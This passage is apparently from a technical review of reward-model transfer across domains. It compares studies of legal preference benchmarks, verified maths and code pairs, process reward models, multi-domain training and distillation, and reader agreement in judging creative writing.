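### From Australian criminal law to American questions

Franzone and colleagues also tested their models on two sets of questions about American law. The first set had 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute, and the model had to score the right conclusion above the opposite one. The second had 117 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam, each with a passage of case law, and the model had to score the right option above a randomly chosen wrong one.

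| Model | Housing statutes: before | Housing statutes: after | Bar questions: before | Bar questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2 | 70.4 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 60.7 | 61.5 |

The 16-point gain on housing law is weaker evidence of transfer between jurisdictions than it appears, because it comes from one model with an unusual starting point. Before training, Ministral scored "Yes" higher on nearly every question, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was "Yes" and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 70.4%, and Franzone and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. At either accuracy, the trained model distinguishes the two kinds of question, which losing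 its preference for "Yes" would not achieve by itself.

Ministral got five more of the 117 bar questions right, a gain that could easily be chance. Franzone and colleagues suggest that grounding transfers more readily than reasoning about a particular jurisdiction's law. Their results fit that view, but the two Qwen models hardly improved on either set.

All three models had trained on the general grounding pairs as well as the Australian ones. Without a model trained only on the general pairs, we can't tell whether the Australian criminal law pairs contributed anything. The transfer to American law may have come from the Wikipedia and news pairs instead.

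### Comparisons from Chinese law

Huang and colleagues' benchmark requires much more legal knowledge. It covers 41 kinds of task in Chinese law, from reciting statutes and analysing evidence to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the responses. For each task, annotators with legal training used the reference answer to write a rubric, a list of the points that a good response needs. A fixed rule or a Gemini model scored the responses against the rubric, and Huang and colleagues paired responses whose scores clearly differed. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the benchmark consists of the 1,331 pairs on which their verdict matched the automatic one.

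One question asks what an authority should do if a company fails to pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The preferred response gives the surcharge as 3% of the fine per day, capped at the amount of the fine. The rejected response is a tidy numbered list that gives the rate only as "a specified proportion". Someone who didn't know the rate could easily prefer the list.

A prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored highest, at 86.9%. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time, excluding ties, so the best judge is about as consistent with the labels as people are with one another. General reward models scored lower, with *Skywork-Reward-V2* reaching 78.1% when built on Qwen3-8B and 70.9% when built on Llama-3.1-8B.

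Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law. But their best judges are far larger than these reward models, so size may account for much of the difference. For a fairer comparison, the next table keeps the base model the same. It includes the models they trained on 39,000 legal comparisons of their own.

| Base model | Prompted judge | General comparisons, discriminative | Legal comparisons, discriminative | Legal comparisons, generative |
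|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 78.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | – | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 70.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 71.4 | – | – |

All three Skywork models trained on general comparisons beat their prompted base models. The gain was 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.2 for the small Llama. General comparisons therefore help in law, but they help less with the stronger base models, perhaps because those models could already use most of what they knew.

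The training recipe also matters. The first-generation Skywork model scored far below its prompted base model in counselling, but in law it scored 67.0%, about the same as its base.

The two larger Skywork models also rank in opposite order on general and legal tests. On seven general benchmarks, the Llama-3.1-8B version averages 85.8 and the Qwen3-8B version 79.3. In Chinese law, the Qwen version leads by seven points, so a developer who chose between them on general benchmarks would have picked the weaker model for that domain. The prompted base models differ by eight points in the same direction, so the lead probably comes from what the Qwen base model had already learned.

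Some of that knowledge may be of Chinese rather than of law. Every task is in Chinese, and Huang and colleagues have no comparable test in another language or on non-legal Chinese, so their results can't separate the effect of changing the field from the effect of changing the language.

Some models may also score higher because they prefer longer responses. Preferred responses are on average a third longer than rejected ones, and nearly twice as long in tasks about decisions, such as sentencing. In knowledge tasks the lengths are almost equal. The first-generation Skywork model scored 61.4% on knowledge and 72.6% on decisions, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on knowledge than on decisions. A preference for long responses would produce a gap like Skywork's, although the tasks differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always choosing the longer response.

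### Training on 39,000 legal comparisons

Huang and colleagues built their own training data from legal questions with reference answers, about five-sixths of them from exam material. Two language models wrote six responses to each question, GPT-5.2 scored the responses against the reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair.

Qwen3-8B scored 73.0% as a discriminative model after this training, compared with 75.7% when prompted. It also did worse than the Skywork model built on the same base, a transfer gap of about minus five points. This shows that a large, well-curated general dataset can beat a much smaller specialist one. Skywork's pairs outnumbered the legal pairs by more than 600 to one, and the legal pairs came largely from exams, while the benchmark includes drafting and long documents. Huang and colleagues did not train on general and legal comparisons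 together, so the result doesn't show whether legal comparisons would add anything to general ones.

Qwen3-8B improved to 79.0% when trained as a generative model, which sees both responses together. Written reasoning probably doesn't explain much of its lead over the discriminative version, since Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate as a prompted judge with its reasoning mode off (76.6%) than on (75.7%). Generative training may preserve more of the base model's existing ability than discriminative training does, because the task is closer to the one the model performs when prompted.

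For Qwen2.5-7B, discriminative training worked better, raising accuracy from 65.8% to 72.6%. The two discriminative models ended up within half a point of each other, although their base models were ten points apart. Both models seem to have learned much the same standard from the legal data, one that was better than the weaker model's original standard but worse than the stronger model's.

More legal data did not always help either. The discriminative Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.0% with only 6,000 pairs from an existing legal dataset, and adding 33,000 exam pairs changed that by less than half a point. The same addition raised the discriminative Qwen3-8B from 68.4% to 73.0%.

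### What reference answers add

Giving the judge a reference answer was more reliable than training. It raised scores from 86.9% to 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 80.5% to 88.7% for GPT-5.2, and from 75.7% to 82.3% for Qwen3-8B. With a reference, Qwen3-8B outperformed every version of it trained on legal comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 71.1% with a reference, slightly below its discriminative version.

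Part of the gain arises because the annotators used the same reference answers to write the rubrics behind the labels. Still, the gains were largest where the law gives a definite answer. With a reference, Qwen3-14B rose from 76.6% to 90.7% on knowledge tasks, and GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9% to 93.9% on decisions. On legal writing, GPT-5.2 gained six points, but GPT-4o lost three and Kimi K2.5 lost five. A single reference answer is a poor guide for judging a defence pleading, because a lawyer could write a good one in several ways.

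Asking LLM judges to write their own rubric first did not help consistently, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's score by nearly nine points. Huang and colleagues think these rubrics were too generic, emphasising clarity and completeness over the legal issues in the case. If so, the judges used a general standard because they lacked the specialist knowledge to apply a legal one.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on LegalRewardBench predicts which models choose better answers in practice. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and ten judges and reward models each picked one answer per question. Ranking the models by the scores of the answers they picked gave almost the same order as LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the differences in score were small. Taking a single answer without selection scored 51.0 on average,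 compared with 52.4 for the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork V2 and 54.3 for the best judge. The first-generation Skywork model did no better than no selection, at 50.9.

### Checking a text and judging a case

The two studies seem to disagree about general comparisons because they test different abilities. Franzone and colleagues give the model the relevant law, or deliberately leave it out, and mostly ask whether the answer fits the text. Training on Wikipedia and news improved that ability in law. Huang and colleagues usually give the model no reference, so it has to know facts such as the surcharge on an unpaid fine or the usual sentence for an offence. When they do supply a reference answer, much of the task is again checking against a text, and general models do better without any legal training.

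The skill of checking an answer against a text appears to transfer more readily than legal judgement. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies also differ in language, legal system and type of reward model, and neither isolates the effect of giving the model the relevant law. The practical difference could still be large. For a tool that answers questions from retrieved statutes, general grounding comparisons may provide much of the preference data needed, provided that they also penalise needless refusals. A reward model for pleadings or sentencing needs legal knowledge from its base model or from specialists.

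Even Huang and colleagues' benchmark leaves out much of what lawyers mean by judgement, because they favoured tasks with fairly clear criteria and dropped pairs on which the human check disagreed with the rubric score. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to assess a language model's responses to 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. The model had written responses to each task at three intended levels of quality. Attorneys who compared two responses directly preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When attorneys scored responses against expert-written rubrics, the scores matched the intended order only 54.2% of the time, little better than chance.

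Rubrics may therefore miss qualities that attorneys notice in a direct comparison, such as strategy or persuasive force. The intended order came from the prompts, so an attorney who disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong. But if that order is roughly right, about a third of individual comparisons by experienced lawyers are wrong. Combining the comparisons for each task recovered the order well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. A reward model for this kind of work would therefore need several expert opinions per task. Yang and colleagues value the attorney time behind their 30 tasks, including the rubric scoring, at about $48,500.

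## Mathematics and code: domains where answers can be checked

A program can check answers to most textbook maths problems and many programming tasks, but to few legal questions. Researchers in maths and code can therefore label one response right and another wrong without asking anyone which they prefer. This lets them test whether a general reward model gives the higher score to the correct answer or to the one that looks better. Checked answers also make comparisons easy to produce, so developers have less need for comparisons from other domains. The more important questions are whether maths and code data help elsewhere, and whether one model can learn several fields with checkable answers at once.

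### From a checked answer to a preference pair

Developers usually check whether a maths solution reaches the right final answer and whether a program passes all its test cases, according to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). To build preference pairs, developers sample several responses to a problem, check each one, and pair a right one with a wrong one.

The choice of wrong response affects how hard a pair is to judge. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and pairs a random correct response with the wrong response that a reward model scored highest. Because that model often scored wrong answers above right ones, the study kept only pairs in which the correct response scored at least 2 points higher. This filter removes the model's mistakes, so the remaining pairs can't be used to measure that model's accuracy.

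Developers can also create preference pairs for code by inserting a bug into a working program. One dataset built this way, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses for training, omits comments that would reveal the bug. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) also collected programmers' changes to public code on GitHub and treated the later version as the preferred one. They used language models to check that each change had a single clear purpose. The resulting pairs cover speed, memory use, readability and security, which ordinary test cases mostly don't measure.

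The accuracy of the labels depends on the check, since a maths solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and a buggy program can pass weak tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares two code reward models, one trained on solutions checked with verified tests and the other on solutions checked with machine-written tests. A language model trained with the first scored 16.0% on CodeForces competition problems, while one trained with the second scored 11.6%. The two training sets also contained different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

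### Correctness and presentation

General reward models have a mixed record on simple maths. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared reward models' scores for model-written GSM8K solutions with their scores for the dataset's own solutions. The original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had an error rate above 12%, often scoring a wrong solution above the dataset's, but the next version did much better.

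In code, a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how the two programs it compares are presented. Most of Paul and colleagues' correctness pairs are a buggy and a fixed version of the same program. On these pairs, the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork V2 was right 87% of the time, and *WorldPM* fine-tuned on RLHFlow was right 86% of the time. On a second test, whose pairs contain tricks meant to fool an automatic judge, these models scored between 56% and 60%. CodeScaler-8B, which is specialized for code, matched them on the first test but scored 72% to 75% on the second. The two tests use different programs, so presentation may not explain the entire drop, but the general models clearly relied on cues that were easy to fake.

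A reward model can learn the same reliance from code comparisons if annotators also consider comments and coding style, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues trained a model on only that dataset's code subset and tested it on RM-Bench. It scored 94.0% on pairs where the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, and 52.2% on pairs where the wrong response was. On RM-Bench's code section, it scored 65.5%, while a model trained only on the science subset scored 68.5%. Removing the code subset from the full dataset raised code accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%.

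Wang and colleagues suggest that the criterion is the cause. Only correctness counts on these tests, and the correct programs often have no comments. If so, this is criterion shift within one field, so a developer can't assume that data labelled "code" suits every code task.

### Code reward models with and without general comparisons

Paul and colleagues tested preference pretraining by training one 8-billion-parameter model on more than 350,000 code pairs and another on about 110,000 general pairs followed by the same code pairs. The table gives accuracy on their code benchmark, with two outside models for comparison.

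| Training data | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AceMath-72B) | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| General (Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Code only | 86.4 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| General, then code | 89.4 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 90.2 |

The general stage added 3.0 points on correctness, 2.0 on readability and 1.2 on security, and almost nothing on speed or memory use. This suggests that general data can help even when there are hundreds of thousands of target pairs. However, the general set contained some code, and Paul and colleagues didn't test a version without it, so part of the gain may come from the extra code.

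The Skywork model and Paul and colleagues' models all start from Qwen3-8B, so the table also gives a rough transfer gap for each criterion. General data did about one point better than code data on correctness. Code data did better by over 5 points on readability, 14 on security and 17 on speed and memory use. Skywork's dataset was far larger and probably included code too. Even so, these results suggest that a general model can learn to recognise working code without learning what makes code fast or secure.

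Leaving the general subset of HelpSteer3-Preference out of training lowered the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's maths section from 82.7% to 74.1%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the code section (66.2% against 66.1%). The general comparisons evidently helped the model judge maths, even though the dataset also had a science subset that included maths.

### From mathematical steps to law and biology

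The maths-trained model in the table did well on code correctness but little better than chance on several other criteria. Paul and colleagues found the same pattern for maths reward models in general, with the benefit limited to algorithmic code. Zeng and colleagues tested transfer to more distant subjects with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

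*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each of about 150 multiple-choice questions per subject. The simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote. A process reward model can improve on this by weighting each solution's vote by the score of its weakest step. If nine solutions scoring 0.3 each give answer A and seven scoring 0.8 each give B, A wins the majority vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 5.6 to 2.7.

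The next table shows the accuracy of the plain vote and the points gained by weighting. The two maths-trained models learned from human-labelled steps. VersaPRM is the Llama model after further training on 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority vote | Maths-trained, Qwen | Maths-trained, Llama | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
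| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |

The maths-trained models helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions involve calculation, but barely helped in law, biology or philosophy. A gain of 0.35 points in law, for example, is about half a question. For Qwen, this is partly because it started from a version specialised in maths. But the maths-trained Llama did little better, and Llama gained nearly eight points in law after training on other subjects.

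VersaPRM was trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so it might only have learned their format. Zeng and colleagues checked this by training one model on the maths part of the new data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The second model did better outside maths and slightly better in maths too, so the variety of subjects mattered.

The step labels were rough. A larger Llama model looked for the first bad step in each solution, and a manual check suggested that it labelled about 75% of the solutions correctly. Without the reference answer and written definitions of good and bad steps, the model's agreement with the manual check fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions it had originally labelled correct.

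A step label records whether one step is sound. Labellers don't compare two responses, as they do for preference pairs, or weigh correctness against tone or length. The standard is therefore nearly the same in maths and law, so the poor transfer is more likely due to missing knowledge than to criterion shift. Forum votes reflect more than soundness, which may be why votes from StackExchange's mathematics board transferred so well to general chat.

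The gains don't measure pairwise accuracy either. If all 16 solutions give the same wrong answer, no weighting can help, so a model could tell good legal reasoning from bad fairly often and still produce little gain. The results show that learning to check mathematical steps doesn't teach a model to check legal ones, but not how well preference pairs from maths would work in law.

### When joint training helps and when domains compete

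If maths data alone doesn't carry over to other fields, a developer can train one reward model on several fields together. When Paul and colleagues did this, their full model beat models trained on a single criterion, even on that criterion. It scored 86.1% on readability, compared with 71.1% for the readability model, but led by only 1.4 points on correctness. The single-criterion models had fewer pairs to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

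Stating the criterion also helped. Most of the training prompts named the quality to judge, and a version trained without these instructions averaged 87.9% instead of 89.8%. This version scored below a single-criterion model only on speed, where it got 80.8% and the model trained on speed alone got 82.7%.

Joint training worked less well for Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*. They used about 25,000 preference pairs each from maths, code and safety to compare a generative reward model trained on all three domains with specialists trained on one each. During reinforcement learning, each model critiqued two responses, gave a verdict, and earned a reward if the verdict matched the label.

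Su and colleagues use the term cross-domain interference for what happens when training on one domain undoes progress in another. Let L_e be the loss in domain e, g_e its gradient (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), λ_e the domain's weight in training and η the step size. One joint training step changes the loss in domain e by about

ΔL_e ≈ −η [ λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e · g_d) ],

where the sum runs over the other domains d. The first term always lowers the loss. The second also lowers it if the gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they conflict. With two equally weighted domains, if ‖g_e‖² is 1 and the product of the two gradients is −1.5, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and domain e gets worse.

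Their evidence of conflict comes from accuracy, not from measured gradients. The table averages four tests per domain for models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Specialist in each domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Joint method, maths data only | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Joint method, maths and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
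| Joint method, all three | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Specialists distilled into one model | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

Training on maths preference data alone raised the reward model's accuracy on code by almost six points, and adding code data then raised its accuracy on maths slightly. But maths and safety data seem to interfere with each other, since training on maths lowered accuracy on safety, and adding safety data lowered accuracy on maths by three points. This may be because judging maths and code requires careful checking for errors, while judging safety depends on what the user intends and whether a refusal is justified.

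The size of the conflict is uncertain. Training the maths specialist and running the joint method on only maths data should be almost the same experiment, yet their scores differ by three points, as much as the loss attributed to safety. Su and colleagues don't explain this difference. Some of the shortfall relative to the specialists may therefore come from the training runs and not from mixing domains.

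The kind of reward model may matter as well. Wang and colleagues' discriminative model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 68.9% on JudgeBench, a test of telling correct from incorrect responses. Separate discriminative models trained on only the English or multilingual part scored higher, at 73.7% and 69.4%. But the generative model trained on all the data scored 75.1%, higher than the generative models trained on either part. The generative and discriminative models had different base models, so this is only weak evidence that writing out its reasoning helps a model apply different standards to different prompts.

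### Training specialists first, then combining them

To avoid the conflict, Su and colleagues train the three specialists separately and then distil them into one model, the student. The student starts from the base model and writes its own critique of each pair. The specialist for that domain then gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is

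log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gave it 0.6, the signal is about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gave it 0.05 instead, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas in joint training a single reward for the verdict applies to the entire critique.

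Maths critiques were long and made up 63% of the tokens, so Su and colleagues reweighted the domains to count equally. They also gave the specialists written criteria that the student did not receive. The distilled model averaged 79.5% over the 12 tests in the table, compared with 76.2% for the joint model. Its average fell to 77.6% without the reweighting and to about 77.8% without the criteria, so removing either one cut its lead by more than half. As Su and colleagues describe it, the joint model had neither, so separating the domains accounts for only part of the improvement.

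On a wider set of 16 tests, the distilled model beat the joint one by 3.3 points with the DeepSeek base and 4.0 with Qwen2.5-7B. It slightly outperformed the specialists with DeepSeek but scored two points below them with Qwen. Despite interference, joint training still improved on the prompted base models by 5 to 10 points.

In one published example, a problem leads to the equation r² + rs + s² = 0. One response solves it correctly, and the other wrongly rewrites the left side as (r + s)². The joint model preferred the wrong response because it was more concise, while the distilled model expanded the square and found the error. Su and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often either model makes such mistakes.

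Results outside the three training domains were mixed. On chat pairs from RM-Bench, the distilled model scored 61.0%, the base model 59.4% and the joint model 58.1%. On RMB, the distilled model scored 5.3 points higher than the joint one at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but 2.8 points lower (65.0% against 67.7%) at choosing between two. These conflicting results give no clear evidence that either method improves judgements of creative work. The distilled model's chat gain over the base model is small next to the gains of 11 to 19 points in maths, code and safety, so most of what it learned seems specific to the domains it trained on.

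## Creative writing: domains where the standard is taste

No program can check whether a short story is good. A reward model can still score well on many story comparisons by detecting that one version is ungrammatical, ignores the prompt or stops too early. If both versions are fluent, complete and about equally long, the model has to predict which one readers will enjoy more. Correctness and completeness, the qualities most likely to be shared across domains, no longer help tell the two apart. If general comparisons teach only those qualities, accuracy on these pairs should fall to about 50%.

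### Pairs with few errors to find

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, from fiction, poetry and scripts to advertising and product manuals. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

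The matching between preferred and rejected responses is imperfect. Preferred English responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Some plain faults may also remain, because the median rejected Chinese response scored 1, and the guidelines for that score include awkward wording and answers in the wrong language.

| Model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
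|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Discriminative | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Discriminative | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B | Discriminative, for maths | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
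| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The discriminative models average 52.7% and the 14 prompted judges 53.9%, which Ying and colleagues describe as no better than chance. But RM-Mistral scored 62.6%, which guessing would almost never produce on 1,200 pairs. There also seems to be a mistake in the data, since AceMath and the larger Skywork model are unrelated but have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

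Ying and colleagues contrast these averages with 81.8% for generative reward models and conclude that judging taste requires written reasoning. But 81.8% is one model's English score, and the three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. All three write out their reasoning, yet the two with 7 billion parameters differ by 25 points in English, so the base model or the training data must matter a great deal. Among the prompted judges, those that reason at length did no better than the others. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse user preferences, a discriminative Skywork model scores higher on writing (67.7%) than a generative verifier (62.4%).

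Accuracy also varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and the larger Skywork model 81.8%, but nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests it had only about 11 pairs. The differences between larger genres are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.2% of Chinese fiction pairs but only 44.9% of Chinese promotional pairs.

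### What votes on stories add

Forum votes provide plenty of data on which stories readers prefer. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so they paired two stories only if the later one had more votes. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar vote totals. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from after it.

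The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time levelled off at 65%. Another, trained on a million pairs without the length correction, levelled off at 70% and had a strong bias toward longer stories. Both did worse than the same model trained on the much smaller filtered set.

The best discriminative and generative models trained on the filtered pairs reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benefit of training is clearer when model size is fixed, since a prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% and a trained 8B Llama scored 78%. Teaching the generative models to write out reasons first lowered their accuracy to 72%, which is further evidence against Ying and colleagues' explanation. But reasoning may not always hurt, since *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7%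 for a judge that writes critiques, on what appears to be the same test.

Fein and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on general chat, so their results don't measure a transfer gap. The test labels also come from the same forum as the training labels, so a model can gain accuracy by learning that forum's taste. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay.

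They also tested the model with readers outside the forum. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories and asked crowdworkers to compare the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The crowdworkers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories by the model's scores, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

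In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, including general reward models, could pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing would score 25%. Three general reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.9%, 31.0% and 31.1%, and the prompted base model scored 24.3%. After training on about 100,000 story comparisons, the same base model scored 61.4%. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% when prompted and 75.0% after the same training.

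Story comparisons therefore supply something that these general datasets lack, but it may not come mainly from readers' votes. Only about 6,000 of the training pairs used readership figures. In about 40,000 others, the rejected story was either a language model's rewrite of a human story or a continuation the model wrote without seeing the human one. A language model labelled most of the remaining pairs. Language models also produced most of the initial test rankings, which people then checked, so some of the improvement may be better agreement with language models.

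### Training on professional writers' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on paragraphs that language models drafted and professional writers then edited, with the edited version as the preferred one. They trained on 1,000 of the 1,282 paragraphs and tested on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, four with expert labels and one, LM Arena, with crowd votes. The table compares their best model with a general reward model, a prompted judge and Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text.

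| Test set | What it compares | Trained on edits | Skywork-8B | GPT-4o, prompted | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 99.8 | 90.3 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | Longer stories, AI and human | 80.6 | 68.1 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, crowd votes | 51.0 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
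| Average | | 74.3 | 60.5 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

Part of the trained model's lead could come from recognising machine prose, since a detector that does not assess quality got every Synthetic Mirror pair right. Without that set, the averages are 67.9% for the model trained on edits, 53.0% for Skywork and 49.3% for GPT-4o. Style Mimic is a better test of taste because people wrote both texts in each pair. In about two-thirds of these pairs, Skywork gave the higher score to the text that the experts had rejected.

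Chakrabarty and colleagues then had nine professional writers rank versions of 100 AI-written texts, and the model's scores agreed with the writers' preferences 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when their scores were within half a point on a ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when the scores were more than three points apart.

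What the model learned from writers did not transfer to other readers. It scored about 50% on crowd votes and 24.0% on Xia and colleagues' four-story test, the latter about the same as guessing. Creative writing evidently contains several domains with different criteria, so comparisons from one kind of reader may not help predict the preferences of another.

Describing the desired taste in a prompt may not work well either. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average from 40.9% to 54.3%, and further examples did not help. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models trained directly on people's choices with models that saw only how a text scored on written criteria and automatic checks. Those scores captured at least 85% of the learnable preference in code, maths, journalism and law, but 61% to 85% in creative writing,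 humour and peer review. A prompted judge would miss any part of a taste that nobody has put into words.

### Missing taste or divided readers

The low scores could mean that general preference data doesn't capture literary taste, or that readers disagree too much for any model to score high. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators of general datasets often disagreed about responses to creative requests because of personal taste.

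Researchers usually report agreement as kappa (κ), which is 0 if readers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. A rough accuracy limit follows from it. Suppose that in every pair a share p of readers prefers the more popular text. Two readers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If each side wins equally often overall, this gives

p = (1 + √κ) / 2.

If a fraction p of readers prefer the more popular of two texts, a model that always picks that text will match a randomly chosen reader with probability p, and no model that ignores who is reading can do better. This limit is lower for pairs that divide readers more evenly.

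Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare short literary excerpts by people and language models. Agreement on writing quality (κ) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others, which puts the limits at about 82% and 64%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists values slightly below that of the trained readers, from 0.27 to 0.39, for other experts who judged qualities such as pacing and character in 48 stories.

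*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) had 60 people choose between 150-word snippets, with three readers per pair. Average agreement between readers was κ = 0.14, which limits accuracy to 69% when predicting one reader's choice and about 77% when predicting the majority verdict of three. A model trained on the majority verdicts predicted them with 67.7% accuracy, and a language model prompted without examples did about as well. The prompted model had therefore learned about as much of these readers' collective taste from general training as the trained model learned from roughly 1,800 comparisons.

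If disagreement reflects stable personal taste, a model of a single reader could exceed these limits. Chung and colleagues report 75.8% accuracy for models trained on about 90 choices by one person, but they tested on ten pairs at a time and kept the best result from ten rounds of training. A model that guessed at random in each round would average about 74% this way. Real models change less between rounds, so their scores are inflated less, but the result is still weak evidence that personal taste is easy to learn.

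Disagreement among voters probably explains much of the low accuracy in predicting ordinary people's individual votes. No model in the edit-training study exceeded 60% accuracy on LM Arena. Disagreement may also partly explain *WorldPM*'s flat results on subjective tests.

Disagreement among readers explains much less on WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench, which both leave out close pairs. One model matched 81.8% of WritingPreferenceBench's English labels, so those labels are at least that predictable, even if length accounts for some of the accuracy. On LitBench, training on story votes raised accuracy by 20 points at the same model size, which would be impossible if disagreement among readers capped accuracy near 58%.

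Disagreement also cannot explain scores well below chance, such as Skywork's 34.0% on Style Mimic and o3's 42.0% on Chinese writing. These models tended to prefer what the annotators rejected, as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness models did on each other's data. At least some general models have therefore learned preferences that conflict with those of the people judging the writing.

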